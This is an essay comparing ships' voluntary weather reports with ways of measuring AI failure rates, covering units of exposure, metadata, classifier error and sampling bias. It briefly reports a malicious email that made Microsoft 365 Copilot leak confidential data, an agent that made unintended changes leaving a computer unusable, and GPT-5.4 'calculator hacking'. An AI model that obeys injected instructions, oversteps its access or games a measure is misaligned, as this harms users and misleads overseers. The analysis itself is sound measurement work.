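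The 59 per cent fall in harm per conversation rests on less evidence than it might seem. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies, so the figure only reflects the fall in that share. OpenAI supplied the share for its own models, from a set of deliberately challenging conversations. If ordinary conversations are easier to handle, the estimate of millions of harmful conversations is probably too high. "Mitigating" is also an unfortunate word for a trend in which that estimate rose by 1.6 million, as Mengesha and colleagues in effect concede when they warn that the label doesn't describe absolute scale.

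Self-driving cars are a stronger example. US companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator, which recorded 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The classifier's probability of "mitigating" for this trend is 91 per cent. Although the 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, the example shows that event-triggered reports can produce a decent failure rate if the law makes reporting nearly complete and somebody counts the miles separately.

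Three other cases were unclassifiable: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or voices). Attackers don't publish their failed attempts, so nobody knows the exposure. For the wrongful arrests, the available evidence included a handful of documented cases a year and some 60,000 searches by federal agencies over several years, but no count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them. Declining to classify these cases seems right, but it also shows how little the method can do where companies and governments publish nothing.

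Abraham and colleagues want a panel of experts to judge which phase a type of incident has reached, instead of calculating a rate. They borrow this approach from public health, where officials often have to act on incomplete case counts. The six phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. Each suggests a different response, from quiet monitoring to audits.

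They first tried to assign the phases by statistical rules and checked the results against the California data. The phases derived from the AI Incident Database matched those from the state's collision records in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. The database's incidents per mile driven did appear to fall, but chance could easily have produced a slope of that size (p = 0.27).

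Abraham and colleagues then argued that informed people could do better than the rules. They picked out three milestones from the incident reports: Waymo's first reported incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. The milestones are sensible, and two of them match important changes in the state's data. But the researchers appear to have chosen them after seeing that data, which is a much easier test than an independent panel would face. They also assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that changes in risk come mostly from changes in mileage, but a monitoring scheme needs to be able to detect when that assumption is false.

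Deepfakes have no equivalent of a mileage record, so Abraham and colleagues used a stand-in for exposure: the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that users of the software site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools. After adjusting 296 incidents for this and for media attention, they found a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result held after several changes to their settings. But stars don't measure how many fake videos people make, and they accept that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use. Under their six-phase rules, the recent period was "endemic and mitigated", but they changed this to "unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to work. That may be good judgement, but another panel could reasonably have kept the original label.

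### Messages, tasks, hours or actions

Miles work well as a unit of exposure for cars because a car can crash on any mile it drives. Choosing a unit is harder for an AI agent, which may take a single message from a user and then work for hours, reading files, running programs and sending emails.

Suppose an old agent attempts 10,000 tasks of 20 actions each and fails in 100 of them. Its successor attempts 10,000 harder tasks of 200 actions each and fails in 300. The new agent fails three times as often per task but less than a third as often per action, with 0.15 failures per thousand actions against 0.5. A customer who wants to know whether to trust a finished task needs the rate per task, while an engineer who wants to know whether the model has become more careful might prefer the rate per action.

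Other units have problems too. Failures per hour will rise if the same agent runs on faster computers, since it gets through more work. Counting messages works for chatbots but misses almost everything an agent does between messages. Tokens, the fragments of text that models process, are easy to count, but Trout and colleagues note that reasoning models can use vastly more of them for small gains in performance. Spending changes with prices. The choice of unit makes a large difference in practice. The usage index of Trout and colleagues grew 15-fold or 34-fold depending on which one of its five measures they left out.

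The best unit of exposure is probably an opportunity for the particular failure. For deleted files, exposure would be the number of actions that could delete a file, and for false claims of having finished, it would be the number of tasks that the agent reported as complete. This follows Mengesha and colleagues' definition of exposure, although applying it to agents is an inference. A report could also give the total tasks, actions and hours, which would take little effort and let later analysts choose among them.

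The choice of unit also affects how to draw the sample. A ship can report at noon because there is always weather to observe. If a company inspected whatever its agents were doing at noon, it would see far too many long tasks, since a ten-hour task is 600 times as likely to be in progress then as a one-minute task. The company can avoid this by picking at random from a list of all tasks, including abandoned ones. This keeps the useful part of the ships' rule, which is that the decision to report doesn't depend on whether something went wrong.

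### New kinds of failure

A defender of incident databases could fairly argue that measuring rates is not enough, because a routine count needs a list of failures, and somebody has to notice a new kind of failure before it can go on the list. Frase and Dixon consider reports from journalists, academics and members of the public likely to catch novel or unexpected harms, though *AI Incident Collection* also describes these reports as the messiest kind. Mengesha and colleagues admit that their method will not identify new ways in which AI causes harm.

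Banking has faced this problem too. US banks had to file a highly structured report on any cash transaction above $10,000, and criminals learned to move money in ways that didn't trigger one. A later rule added the Suspicious Activity Report, which includes free text and a set of categories that officials update as new schemes appear. According to Frase and Dixon, these reports are harder to analyse but much better for catching new kinds of crime.

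One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, even if nobody knows how many tasks ran without it. A random sample might take years to include a very rare failure, and a program that looks only for known failures could then miss it. But one case can't show whether the failure happens once in a thousand tasks or once in a billion. Public attention is a poor guide to frequency because, as Frase and Dixon observe, reports tend to peak while a subject is new and then drop away.

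Shipping relies on both danger messages and routine observations, and an AI scheme could connect the two more closely. When a hospital reports a new kind of dosing error, the provider could add it to the list of errors that reviewers look for in the random sample, and check stored samples from earlier months to see how long the error had been happening.

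## What must a report contain, and how accurate are busy observers?

To search its stored samples for a new kind of dosing error, a provider needs the text of each letter and a record of which version of the model wrote it, what instructions the model had, and who or what checked the result. A record of how an observation was made is called metadata. Weather services have collected metadata from ships since 1955 because a ship's readings are hard to use without it.

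### The reading and the ship behind it

The National Weather Service lists ten kinds of information for a ship's report, from cloud and visibility to sea temperature and ice. *Telegram Code format* (2020) sets out the coded version, in which each group of digits begins with a marker that identifies its contents. The group for sea temperature also has a place for the type of measurement.

The type matters because ships measure sea temperature in several ways. An officer can put a thermometer in a bucket of sea water, read one in the engine's cooling-water intake pipe, or read a sensor fixed to the inside of the hull. If intake readings run 0.3 °C warm, two ships using different methods may report 15.0 and 15.3 °C for the same water.

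Other details change little between reports, so the officer doesn't have to send them each time. National services enter them once per ship in a catalogue, which analysts can match to the reports by the ship's call sign. The catalogue format in WMO's *International list of Voluntary Observing Ships* (2015) has 120 elements, including the heights of the barometer and anemometer, the depth at which the ship measures sea temperature, the dates of the latest calibrations and the version of the logbook software.

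Recording the heights of ships' instruments helps reduce errors in the data. Wind usually strengthens with height, so an anemometer 35 metres above the sea typically reads about a tenth more than one at 10 metres. Kent, Woodruff and Berry report in *Metadata from WMO Publication No. 47* (2007) that adjusting for height, which required no new instruments, reduced the estimated random error of air temperatures by 6 per cent and of wind speeds by 13 per cent.

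The catalogue grew over decades. It had 13 fields in the 1950s, according to Berry and Kent (2006) in *WMO Publication 47*. Anemometer height was added in 1970, without specifying the level to measure it from, and barometer height was added in 1995. Even now, a country can register a ship correctly without giving the barometer's position, because only five elements are compulsory: the recruiting country, the call sign, the recruitment date, the type of reporting ship and the general observing practice.

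Port meteorological officers must also photograph the instruments on one group of ships, recruited to supply data good enough for climate research. *Voluntary Observing Ship Climate (VOSClim) Fleet Ship Metadata*, from the US National Centers for Environmental Information, calls the type, location and exposure of instruments "absolutely essential" to interpreting the data correctly.

A good format also has a code for missing data. In IALA's *Weather observation report from ship*, a digital format from the international body for marine navigation aids, humidity runs from 0 to 100 and the value 127 means "not available". Some older archives had no such code for the method of measuring wind. A blank meant that the officer had estimated the wind by eye and a zero meant that an instrument had measured it, so a lost entry looked like an estimate.

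An AI record could easily repeat this mistake. An empty harm field could mean that the patient was fine or that nobody checked. The record needs separate values for "harm", "checked, no harm found" and "not checked".

### What an AI record would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) has the most detailed proposal for what a report on an AI agent should contain. The possible causes of an incident it considers are how the developer built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and the mistakes visible in its behaviour. According to the paper, to test these causes an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and details of the tools the agent used.

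Much of this has a rough counterpart on a ship. The pairs in the table below are inferred from the two formats, and some are looser than others.

| On a ship | In an AI deployment | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Make and model of the instrument | Exact model version | Analysts mix failures from different models |
| Height and position of the instrument | System instructions | A change of instructions looks like a change in the model |
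| Ship's size, cargo and route | Tools and permissions | Nobody can tell how much damage a failure could do |
| Readings before any correction | Activity log | Nobody can check the reporter's conclusion |
| Method of measurement and calibration date | Failure detector and its version | A stricter detector makes the model look less safe |
| Value or "not available" | Outcome or "not checked" | Silence looks like safety |

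A report should have a separate field for system instructions (the system prompt), the text that the developer or deployer gives the model before the user's message, because a small edit to them can greatly change the model's behavior. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. Recording only the model's name would not have helped identify the cause.

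An AI system's tools and permissions determine what damage its mistakes can cause. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. A chatbot without that access could have proposed the same commands without changing anything on the computer.

The activity log records the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. In the hospital case, the log might show that the model received the doctor's notes with the correct dose of 5 milligrams and miscopied it, or that the program that fetches the notes had already changed 5 to 50. The letter would be the same either way, but the provider would need to fix the first fault and the hospital the second.

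Logs can also include the model's written reasoning, though Ezell and colleagues caution that this text doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. Outsiders rarely see these logs. When researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, the public advisories described the attack but omitted the details needed to establish why the agent complied.

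Complete logs contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues separate what companies should report from what they should only keep. A report would give the exact model and system version, the tools, and a redacted log. The company would keep the full log, its record of changes to the system and the state of each tool, and would show them to investigators on request. Ships similarly send a short message ashore and keep a fuller logbook on board.

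However, a company can't show what it has deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules. Some business customers had agreements that providers would store nothing. If the hospital's pharmacists found the wrong dose in an audit six weeks later, the log might already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

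Their list is meant for finding the cause of one incident, so it leaves out the version of the failure classifier, which anyone comparing failure rates also needs. Filling in a record of every sampled task by hand would be far too much work, but software already has most of the information. The deployment could have an entry in a register, as a ship does, and the software could add the current model version and instructions to each record automatically, so a person would mostly need to record the outcome.

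### The forms people actually fill in

Current AI reporting forms fall far short of this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, with forms ranging from 7 to 53 fields. Most had a set field only for the model's name and either left other details to free text or did not ask for them. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, since the same model may be available on a website, through an API or inside another company's product.

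The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. The resulting open-source form, FLARE-AI, has up to 30 fields, 6 of them required. The first questions are whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear, but reports of abuse material go to specialist authorities instead.

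FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable file, which the reporter can send to several organisations at once. An optional field holds a session identifier, which would let a provider find the log. This may be the most useful field on the form, because a user who knows nothing about model versions can still copy an identifier.

The form is new. MIT AI Risk's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) announced it as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring its effect on the number and quality of reports to future research.

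The paper's form is also a format for danger messages. Even a careful form is limited to what the reporter knows. The paper's worked example gives the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", which is the reporter's impression rather than a count divided by exposure. It gives the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a name that OpenAI used for several successive releases.

### Forty-five ships in the North Atlantic

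With good metadata, researchers can find out how accurate the observers are. *The Accuracy of Voluntary Observing Ships' Meteorological Observations* (Kent, Taylor and colleagues, 1993) describes a project that did this for ships in the North Atlantic between 1988 and 1990.

Port meteorological officers from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States recruited 45 ships. The officers recorded which instruments each ship carried, and the researchers rated each sensor's exposure from 0 (airflow fully blocked) to 9. The typical vessel was a container ship 210 metres long, travelling at 17 knots. Because the ships were chosen partly for their record of reporting, the rest of the fleet may have been less accurate, although Kent and colleagues considered the observations typical of the region.

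For about two years, officers used special log sheets to add details to each report, including the ship's speed and heading, the height of the deck cargo, the method of measuring sea temperature, and the wind relative to the ship before any calculation. Twenty-eight ships covered a full year, and eight stopped within six months.

The ships supplied 33,736 observations, and a weather ship called *Cumulus* added 3,656. After removing reports from outside the study area or too close to land, the researchers had 24,952.

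They had no perfect thermometer waiting at each of those places, so they used a weather forecasting model at the UK Met Office. The model combined observations with an earlier forecast to estimate conditions at points on a grid. For each ship report, the researchers worked out the model's value at the ship's position and subtracted it:

difference = ship's reading − model's value

Kent and colleagues compared instruments on ships that never met, without assuming that the model was right. Suppose that engine-room readings average 0.4 °C above the model and hull-sensor readings average 0.1 °C above it. If the model has the same error in both cases, subtracting one average from the other removes that error, and the engine-room readings are 0.3 °C warmer than the hull-sensor readings.

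| Measurement | Main result | Which reading was wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Sea temperature | Engine-room readings about 0.3 °C above hull sensors | Probably the engine room, but later work disagreed |
| Air temperature | About 1.5 °C too warm in the strongest sunshine | The ships' readings |
| Dew point | Fixed boxes up to about 1 °C above hand-held instruments | Probably the boxes |
| Wind speed | Anemometers about 2 knots above visual estimates, in winds up to about 25 knots | Unknown |
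| Pressure | Most ships within 0.5 hPa of the model, a few about 1 hPa off | Some of the barometers |

The assumption that the model has the same error everywhere did not always hold. The error in its air temperatures varied by more than 2 °C across the ocean. Some French ships' thermometers seemed to read warm, but probably only because the ships sailed mostly where the model was too cold. The Dutch ships' thermometers also read warm, though they were much like the German ones, and nobody found out why.

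The sea temperature result is less certain than it first appeared. A re-analysis in *The Accuracy of Meteorological Observations from Voluntary Observing Ships* (Taylor and Kent, 1999) again found engine-room readings too warm, typically by 0.35 °C, although the averages for individual ships ranged from 0.5 °C too cold to 2.3 °C too warm. But Kent and Taylor later concluded, in *The Accuracy of Voluntary Observing Ships' Marine Meteorological Observations*, that the average engine-room error was small. They found that buckets read too cold where the sea loses a lot of heat. A bucket's error depends on the difference between air and sea temperatures, so it is easy to confuse the error with the weather.

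### Rough reports and good averages

A single ship report is imprecise. Taylor and Kent give typical random errors of 1.5 °C for sea temperature, 1.4 °C for air temperature, 2.3 hPa for pressure and about 4 knots for wind. These estimates come from comparing reports from pairs of ships. Two ships some distance apart may disagree because their weather differs, so researchers estimate how much they would disagree at zero distance. That remaining disagreement must come from the observers and their instruments.

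Averaging removes much of this. If errors are independent, the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of reports:

error of the average = error of one report / √(number of reports)

Climate researchers want to know sea temperature to within about 0.2 °C. If a single report has a random error of 1.5 °C, they need to average about 56 independent reports, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of reports and (1.5/0.2)² ≈ 56. But if every ship uses an engine-room thermometer that reads 0.3 °C too warm, the average will also be 0.3 °C too warm, however many reports it includes.

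The officers' worst errors were in arithmetic. About 2,500 reports gave both the wind relative to the ship and the true wind that the officer had calculated from it, so the researchers could redo the calculation. Only about half of the officers' speeds were within 2 knots of the recalculated value, and 30 per cent were off by more than 5 knots. Of the wind directions, 13 per cent were off by more than 50 degrees.

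Errors are common on research ships as well as among busy merchant officers. In the early results of a questionnaire to 300 ships' officers, only 27 per cent used the correct method, and Taylor and Kent cite errors in most of the wind data sets from research ships in a large international ocean experiment. A program like TurboWin can do the calculation reliably. Kent and colleagues thought it would be better still for ships to send the relative wind and the ship's velocity, and for someone ashore to calculate the true wind, but this would have meant changing the international code.

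The same principle should suit AI reports. A hospital could report that the notes gave 5 milligrams, the letter gave 50, and a pharmacist corrected the dose before the patient left. Someone else could then judge how serious the error was, which they couldn't do if the hospital sent only "moderate near miss".

### Why nobody could say which wind was right

The project found a clear 2-knot gap between anemometer readings and visual estimates but could not show which method was at fault. Officers who estimate the wind by eye judge the state of the sea and convert it to a speed using the Beaufort scale, and there was more than one version of that conversion. Anemometer readings can also be wrong, because a ship's hull and bridge can speed up the air or block it.

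Correcting the anemometer readings for height reversed the gap, making the visual estimates higher at most wind speeds. Using a different Beaufort conversion narrowed the gap. Neither correction established whether the visual estimates were accurate, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

The forecasting model didn't help in choosing between the methods. Every ship's average wind was above the model's, whatever method its officers used, and the model probably read 2 to 4 knots too low. *Cumulus* might have provided a standard for comparison, but its winds were probably a knot or two too low because nobody had corrected them for the ship's drift. According to Taylor and Kent, no source of wind data over the ocean was free of error. Buoys seemed to read low in strong winds, and satellites couldn't provide an independent check because scientists had calibrated them against measurements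 made at sea.

Dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air begins to condense, was easier to assess. Ships measure it with two thermometers, one with a wet wick. Poor airflow, a dirty wick and a wick that isn't wet enough all make the result too high, so when two methods disagree, the lower reading is more likely to be right. This favoured the hand-held instruments, which gave lower readings than the fixed boxes. Wind errors can go either way, so the same rule doesn't work for wind.

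The reasoning about dew point might sometimes apply to AI reviewers. If reviewers sometimes miss wrong doses but never report ones that aren't there, the reviewer who finds more is the better one. With vaguer failures, such as misleading advice, reviewers can also report problems that don't exist, so the higher count may come from a reviewer who flags acceptable advice.

### When the yardstick contains the data

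Another weakness of the forecasting model as a reference standard was that it had used ships' reports of pressure, wind and sea temperature, possibly including the report that the researchers were testing. Using that report would pull the model's value towards the ship's and make the ship look more accurate than it is. Air temperature and humidity didn't have this problem because the model didn't use ships' reports of them.

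Where they could, Kent and colleagues repeated the comparison with a forecast made six hours earlier, which could not have used the report being checked. The results were much the same. This is reassuring but not quite conclusive, since a ship whose barometer always reads 1 hPa high may have sent a report with the same error six hours before, in time to influence the forecast.

Visual wind estimates had a similar problem. At night, officers tended to underestimate winds above 15 knots, but not on ships that carried a fixed anemometer. Officers on those ships probably looked at the dial before writing down what was supposed to be a separate estimate.

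Both problems could affect AI. OpenAI has used one of its own models to grade the replies of others, and models trained by the same company, perhaps on some of the same data, may overlook the same mistakes. People who see a classifier's label before they read a conversation may be swayed by it. These are inferences from the ships, but the precautions take little effort. Reviewers should record their own answer before they see the label, and at least some of the grading should come from people or models with no connection to the model being tested.

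### Near misses are judgements

A barometer measures air pressure regardless of the observer's opinion, but no instrument measures a near miss that way. Comparing the dose in the letter with the dose in the notes is close to a measurement, and a simple program could do it. Deciding that the error "could have led to harm" is a judgement about something that didn't happen. One reviewer may reason that the pharmacist always checks, so the patient was never in danger. Another may think the pharmacist could have missed the error on a different day.

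Resolving such disagreements takes human effort, and few organisations could do it for every task. In practice, a failure classifier labels most tasks, and its errors matter a great deal when failures are rare.

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of tasks without a failure that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged tasks are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

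flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.3 per cent of tasks and has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.8 per cent. The true failure rate is then 0.001 / 0.898, or about 0.11 per cent. In a million tasks, only about 1,000 of the 3,000 flags would be real failures. The other 2,000 would be false alarms, because the classifier wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the nearly one million tasks without failures.

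The answer depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33% |
| 99.9% | 0.22% |
| 99.8% | 0.11% |
| 99.7% | 0 |
| 99.6% | −0.11% |

At a specificity of 99.7 per cent, false alarms alone would account for every flag. Since a true rate cannot be negative, a negative estimate means that the assumed specificity is wrong for these tasks or that chance has distorted the sample. Sensitivity matters much less here. If it fell from 90 to 50 per cent while specificity stayed at 99.8 per cent, the estimate would rise only from 0.11 to 0.20 per cent.

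Few companies are likely to know their classifier's specificity to a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 harmless tasks and find that the classifier wrongly flagged two. The estimated specificity is 99.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 99.3 to 99.98, so the true rate of harmful tasks could be anywhere from zero to 0.31 per cent. Reviewers would have to check around 31,000 harmless tasks to know the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points, and the true rate of harmful tasks could still be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.17 per cent.

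Reviewing the flagged tasks takes much less work. If reviewers take 300 of the 3,000 flags at random and find 100 real failures, the flagged group contains roughly 840 to 1,170 failures. The classifier also missed about 110 failures in this example. These are among 997,000 unflagged tasks, or about one in every 9,000, so a random check of 1,000 would probably find none. The company would do better to estimate the number missed from the classifier's sensitivity, which it can measure by running the classifier on known failures.

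### OpenAI's mental health estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often some very rare kinds of conversation occur. It estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicidal planning, the estimates were 0.15 per cent of users and 0.05 per cent of messages. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change such numbers significantly.

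Even with a specificity of 99.99 per cent, a classifier would wrongly flag one harmless message in 10,000. If the figure for psychosis and mania were a plain count of flagged messages, those errors alone could account for all of it, so the figure would not be evidence of any real cases.

Counting users makes the problem worse, because each extra message is another chance for a false alarm. If someone sends 100 harmless messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, that person has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being flagged at least once that week. That is two-thirds of OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning. Outsiders therefore need the classifier's error rates along with the results. OpenAI's estimates may still be right, and clinicians had good reason to take them seriously.

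The same caution applies to OpenAI's newer figures for other kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, for example, was only 0.035 per cent of replies. A false-alarm rate of one in 3,000 would account for nearly all of it.

### What could serve as a reference standard?

A port officer can check a ship's barometer by carrying a good one on board. For AI, the obvious substitute is to have two people review the same task independently and a third settle disagreements. Like comparing neighbouring ships, this measures how much observers differ when they look at the same thing.

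The rate at which two reviewers agree can be misleading when failures are rare. If each flagged 1 per cent of tasks at random, they would still agree on 98 per cent of tasks, nearly always that nothing was wrong. A more informative measure is the share of one reviewer's flagged tasks that the other also flagged.

The overlap can also be used to estimate how many failures both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 failures, the second finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 28 of the first one's 40, or 70 per cent. If the second reviewer found the same share of all failures, the total is 35 / 0.7, or 50. The two lists contain 47 different failures, so about three escaped both reviewers. This method works only if the reviewers miss failures independently, and both may well miss a wrong dose that looks plausible.

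Experts don't always agree, either. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Averaging the judgments of more reviewers would reduce the scatter, but it wouldn't remove the bias if they all used the same unclear definition.

As another check, an independent group could assemble several thousand recorded tasks, plant errors in some of them, and ask every company to run its classifier on the full set. Because the group would know where the errors were, it could count how many wrong doses each classifier missed without searching through a million ordinary letters.

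A shared set of conversations would be useful even where nobody knows the right answer. If one company's classifier flags twice as many of them as another's, the two companies' published failure rates aren't directly comparable. The forecasting model was a similar shared reference for the 45 ships, because their instruments could be compared against it even if it was wrong.

But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and companies could tune their classifiers to a test set they had seen. The organisers would need to keep part of the set secret and replace it regularly. The harmless tasks in the set would also have to resemble real use, because false alarms depend on what people ask. For example, Anthropic used Clio to find false alarms in conversations about Dungeons & Dragons, which a test without such conversations would have missed.

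The best evidence, where it exists, is what happened after the model answered, such as a pharmacist's correction, a failed software test or a refunded payment. These outcomes don't depend on how convincing the answer looked. The deployer usually has this evidence and the provider has the log, so a shared task identifier would let them match the two. A hospital could do this for a few hundred randomly chosen letters a month and use the results to check both its reviewers and the provider's classifier.

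## Which conditions go unobserved?

Pharmacists' corrections can show how well a classifier works on the letters that a hospital and its provider kept, but not on letters that left no record. Ships' weather records have large gaps of this kind, and climate researchers have worked out how much the gaps distort their averages.

### Shipping lanes and storms

Merchant ships mostly follow busy trade routes, so their weather reports cluster there. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) uses 15 times as much data from weather stations on land as from ships, although the ocean covers over 70 per cent of the planet. It is backing a plan for 10,000 commercial ships to be reporting by 2035.

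Reports are especially sparse in the Southern Ocean, around Antarctica. Gulev, Grigorieva and colleagues (2003), in *Assessment of the reliability of wave observations from voluntary observing ships*, divided the oceans into boxes two degrees across and found some southern boxes with fewer than five wave reports a month. In the southern winter, when the waves are highest, the number of reports typically falls by 20 to 30 per cent.

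Ships also avoid storms, even on busy routes. This creates a fair-weather bias, in which the records under-represent bad conditions because few ships were there to report them. In *The Avoidance of High Winds and Seas by Ships*, Sienkiewicz, Phillips and Miller tracked ships by satellite, using the identification signals that commercial vessels must broadcast. During a North Pacific storm with hurricane-force winds in December 2015, they found only one ship in an area of about 860,000 square nautical miles (nearly three million square kilometres). A satellite measured waves of about 19 metres in that storm.

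Captains slow down, delay their passage or change route to avoid storms, sometimes using forecasts for four or more days ahead. Ship tracks around Hurricane Sandy in 2012 suggested that one threshold for avoiding a storm might be 50 knots of wind, though this is an initial estimate from one storm. Some ships are still caught, including several that met hurricane-force winds off the south-eastern United States in February 2016, one of them a cruise ship with more than 6,000 people aboard. Storm reports therefore exist, but many come from ships whose plans went wrong, and the storms they met may not be typical.

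### The 2007 sampling study

Nobody can compare the ships' reports with the reports that absent ships would have sent. Gulev, Jung and Ruprecht (2007), in *Estimation of the impact of sampling errors in the VOS observations*, got around this by taking complete weather data and deliberately throwing most of it away. They used reanalyses, in which a forecasting model combines old observations into a full map of past weather every six hours. The test had four steps:

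1. Calculate the monthly average at each place from all the six-hourly maps.
2. Keep only the values for times and places at which ships had reported, and average those.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get the total sampling error.
4. Keep the same number of values at random times instead, and compare again, to find the error that chance alone would produce.

Every value in this test comes from the reanalysis, not from the ships' thermometers and anemometers, so the averages can differ only because of which hours and places the ships covered.

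In poorly sampled regions, the random errors in monthly averages were 2.5 to 3 °C for air temperature, 3 metres per second for wind speed, 2 to 2.5 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air for humidity, and 15 to 20 per cent for cloud cover. *Surface Forcing of the North Atlantic* (Berry, 2009) reports errors as low as 0.2 °C for air temperature and 0.1 to 0.4 metres per second for wind speed on the shipping lanes and near coasts.

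When Gulev and colleagues used the ships' actual reporting times, the errors in poorly sampled areas were up to 60 per cent larger than the errors from random sampling. Berry summarises the increase as 20 to 30 per cent, so the 60 per cent figure presumably applies to the worst areas.

It would be easy to call all of this extra error fair-weather bias, but some of it has a duller cause. Reports cluster in time as well as in space, and four reports from one storm contain less information than four reports from different weeks. A formula that Berry gives for the variance of an average implies that

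equivalent number of independent reports = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of reports and r is the average correlation between them. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Random times break up these clusters, while actual times preserve both the clusters and the storm avoidance. *Sampling errors in VOS-based sea-air flux climatologies* (2003), which describes an earlier version of the test, uses the actual times to estimate fair-weather bias. The 60 per cent probably combines the two effects.

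Sampling gaps can also distort estimates of long-term change. In the second part of the 2007 study, Gulev and colleagues found places where the heat passing between sea and air trended in opposite directions in the complete data and the ship-like sample. In the Labrador Sea, the ship-like sample did not show the significant trend and year-to-year variation found in the complete data.

The test is weaker where ships are rare, because reanalyses themselves use ships' reports and are least certain there. Gulev and colleagues assumed that the reanalyses reproduced the passing of weather systems well enough. They also repeated the test on seasonal forecasts, which took in no observations as they ran, and found a similar pattern of errors across the oceans. The size of the errors depended on how much the weather varied in each model, so the map of where errors are large is more reliable than the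 exact figures.

### Are the missing waves higher?

Clustering can push an average either way, but storm avoidance should make the sea look calmer than it is. The 2003 wave study tested this with a wave model that calculated conditions every six hours. Using only the model's values for the times and places of ships' reports lowered the average wave height by more than a metre in parts of the Southern Ocean. In July, the error was 1 to 1.5 metres for waves raised by the local wind and 0.5 to 1 metre for swell. The larger error for wind waves fits storm avoidance, since captains avoid large wind waves but not necessarily high swell.

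Gulev and colleagues then randomly picked as many values as there were ship reports in each box and month, and repeated this 20 times. The random error for wind waves reached 1.8 metres in the Southern Ocean in July. Chance could therefore explain a low average in any one box, but it is much less likely to explain low averages across most of an ocean. The fair-weather explanation is a good one there. In the subpolar North Atlantic, however, the ships' sampling made the waves look higher.

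Satellites, which don't avoid storms, measured higher waves than the ships did wherever waves were large, even in areas with many ships. Gulev and colleagues took this as a sign of fair-weather bias everywhere. But the ships also reported higher waves than the satellites did in calmer areas. Officers who overestimate small waves and underestimate large ones would produce the same pattern, so some of the difference may come from errors in their visual estimates rather than from ships avoiding storms.

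Sharmar, Grigorieva and Gulev (2024), in *Comparative assessment of VOS and model wind waves over the global oceans*, repeated the exercise for 1980 to 2019. Sampling errors were several times larger outside the major shipping routes than along them. But in some regions sampling affected extreme waves differently from averages, so a record that gives a good estimate of average conditions may still give a poor estimate of extremes.

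### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Long tasks are one equivalent of rough weather for AI systems. Anthropic found in January 2026 that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer. A record with too few long tasks will therefore overstate how often the model succeeds.

Suppose that 90 per cent of tasks are easy and fail 0.1 per cent of the time, while 10 per cent are hard and fail 5 per cent of the time. The true failure rate is

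0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

Now suppose that a hard task is only one-fifth as likely as an easy one to enter the records. The hard tasks then count as if they were 2 per cent of the total instead of 10:

(0.9 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%) / (0.9 + 0.02) ≈ 0.21%

The estimate is about a third of the true rate, and collecting more data would make the company more confident in it without correcting it. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.32 per cent with 10,000 recorded tasks, and from about 0.20 to 0.22 per cent with a million.

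Reweighting can repair the estimate if the company knows how common each type of task really is. Out of 100,000 tasks, the records might look like this:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Performed | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Recorded | 90,000 | 2,000 |
| Recorded failures | 90 | 100 |
| Failure rate in the records | 0.1% | 5% |

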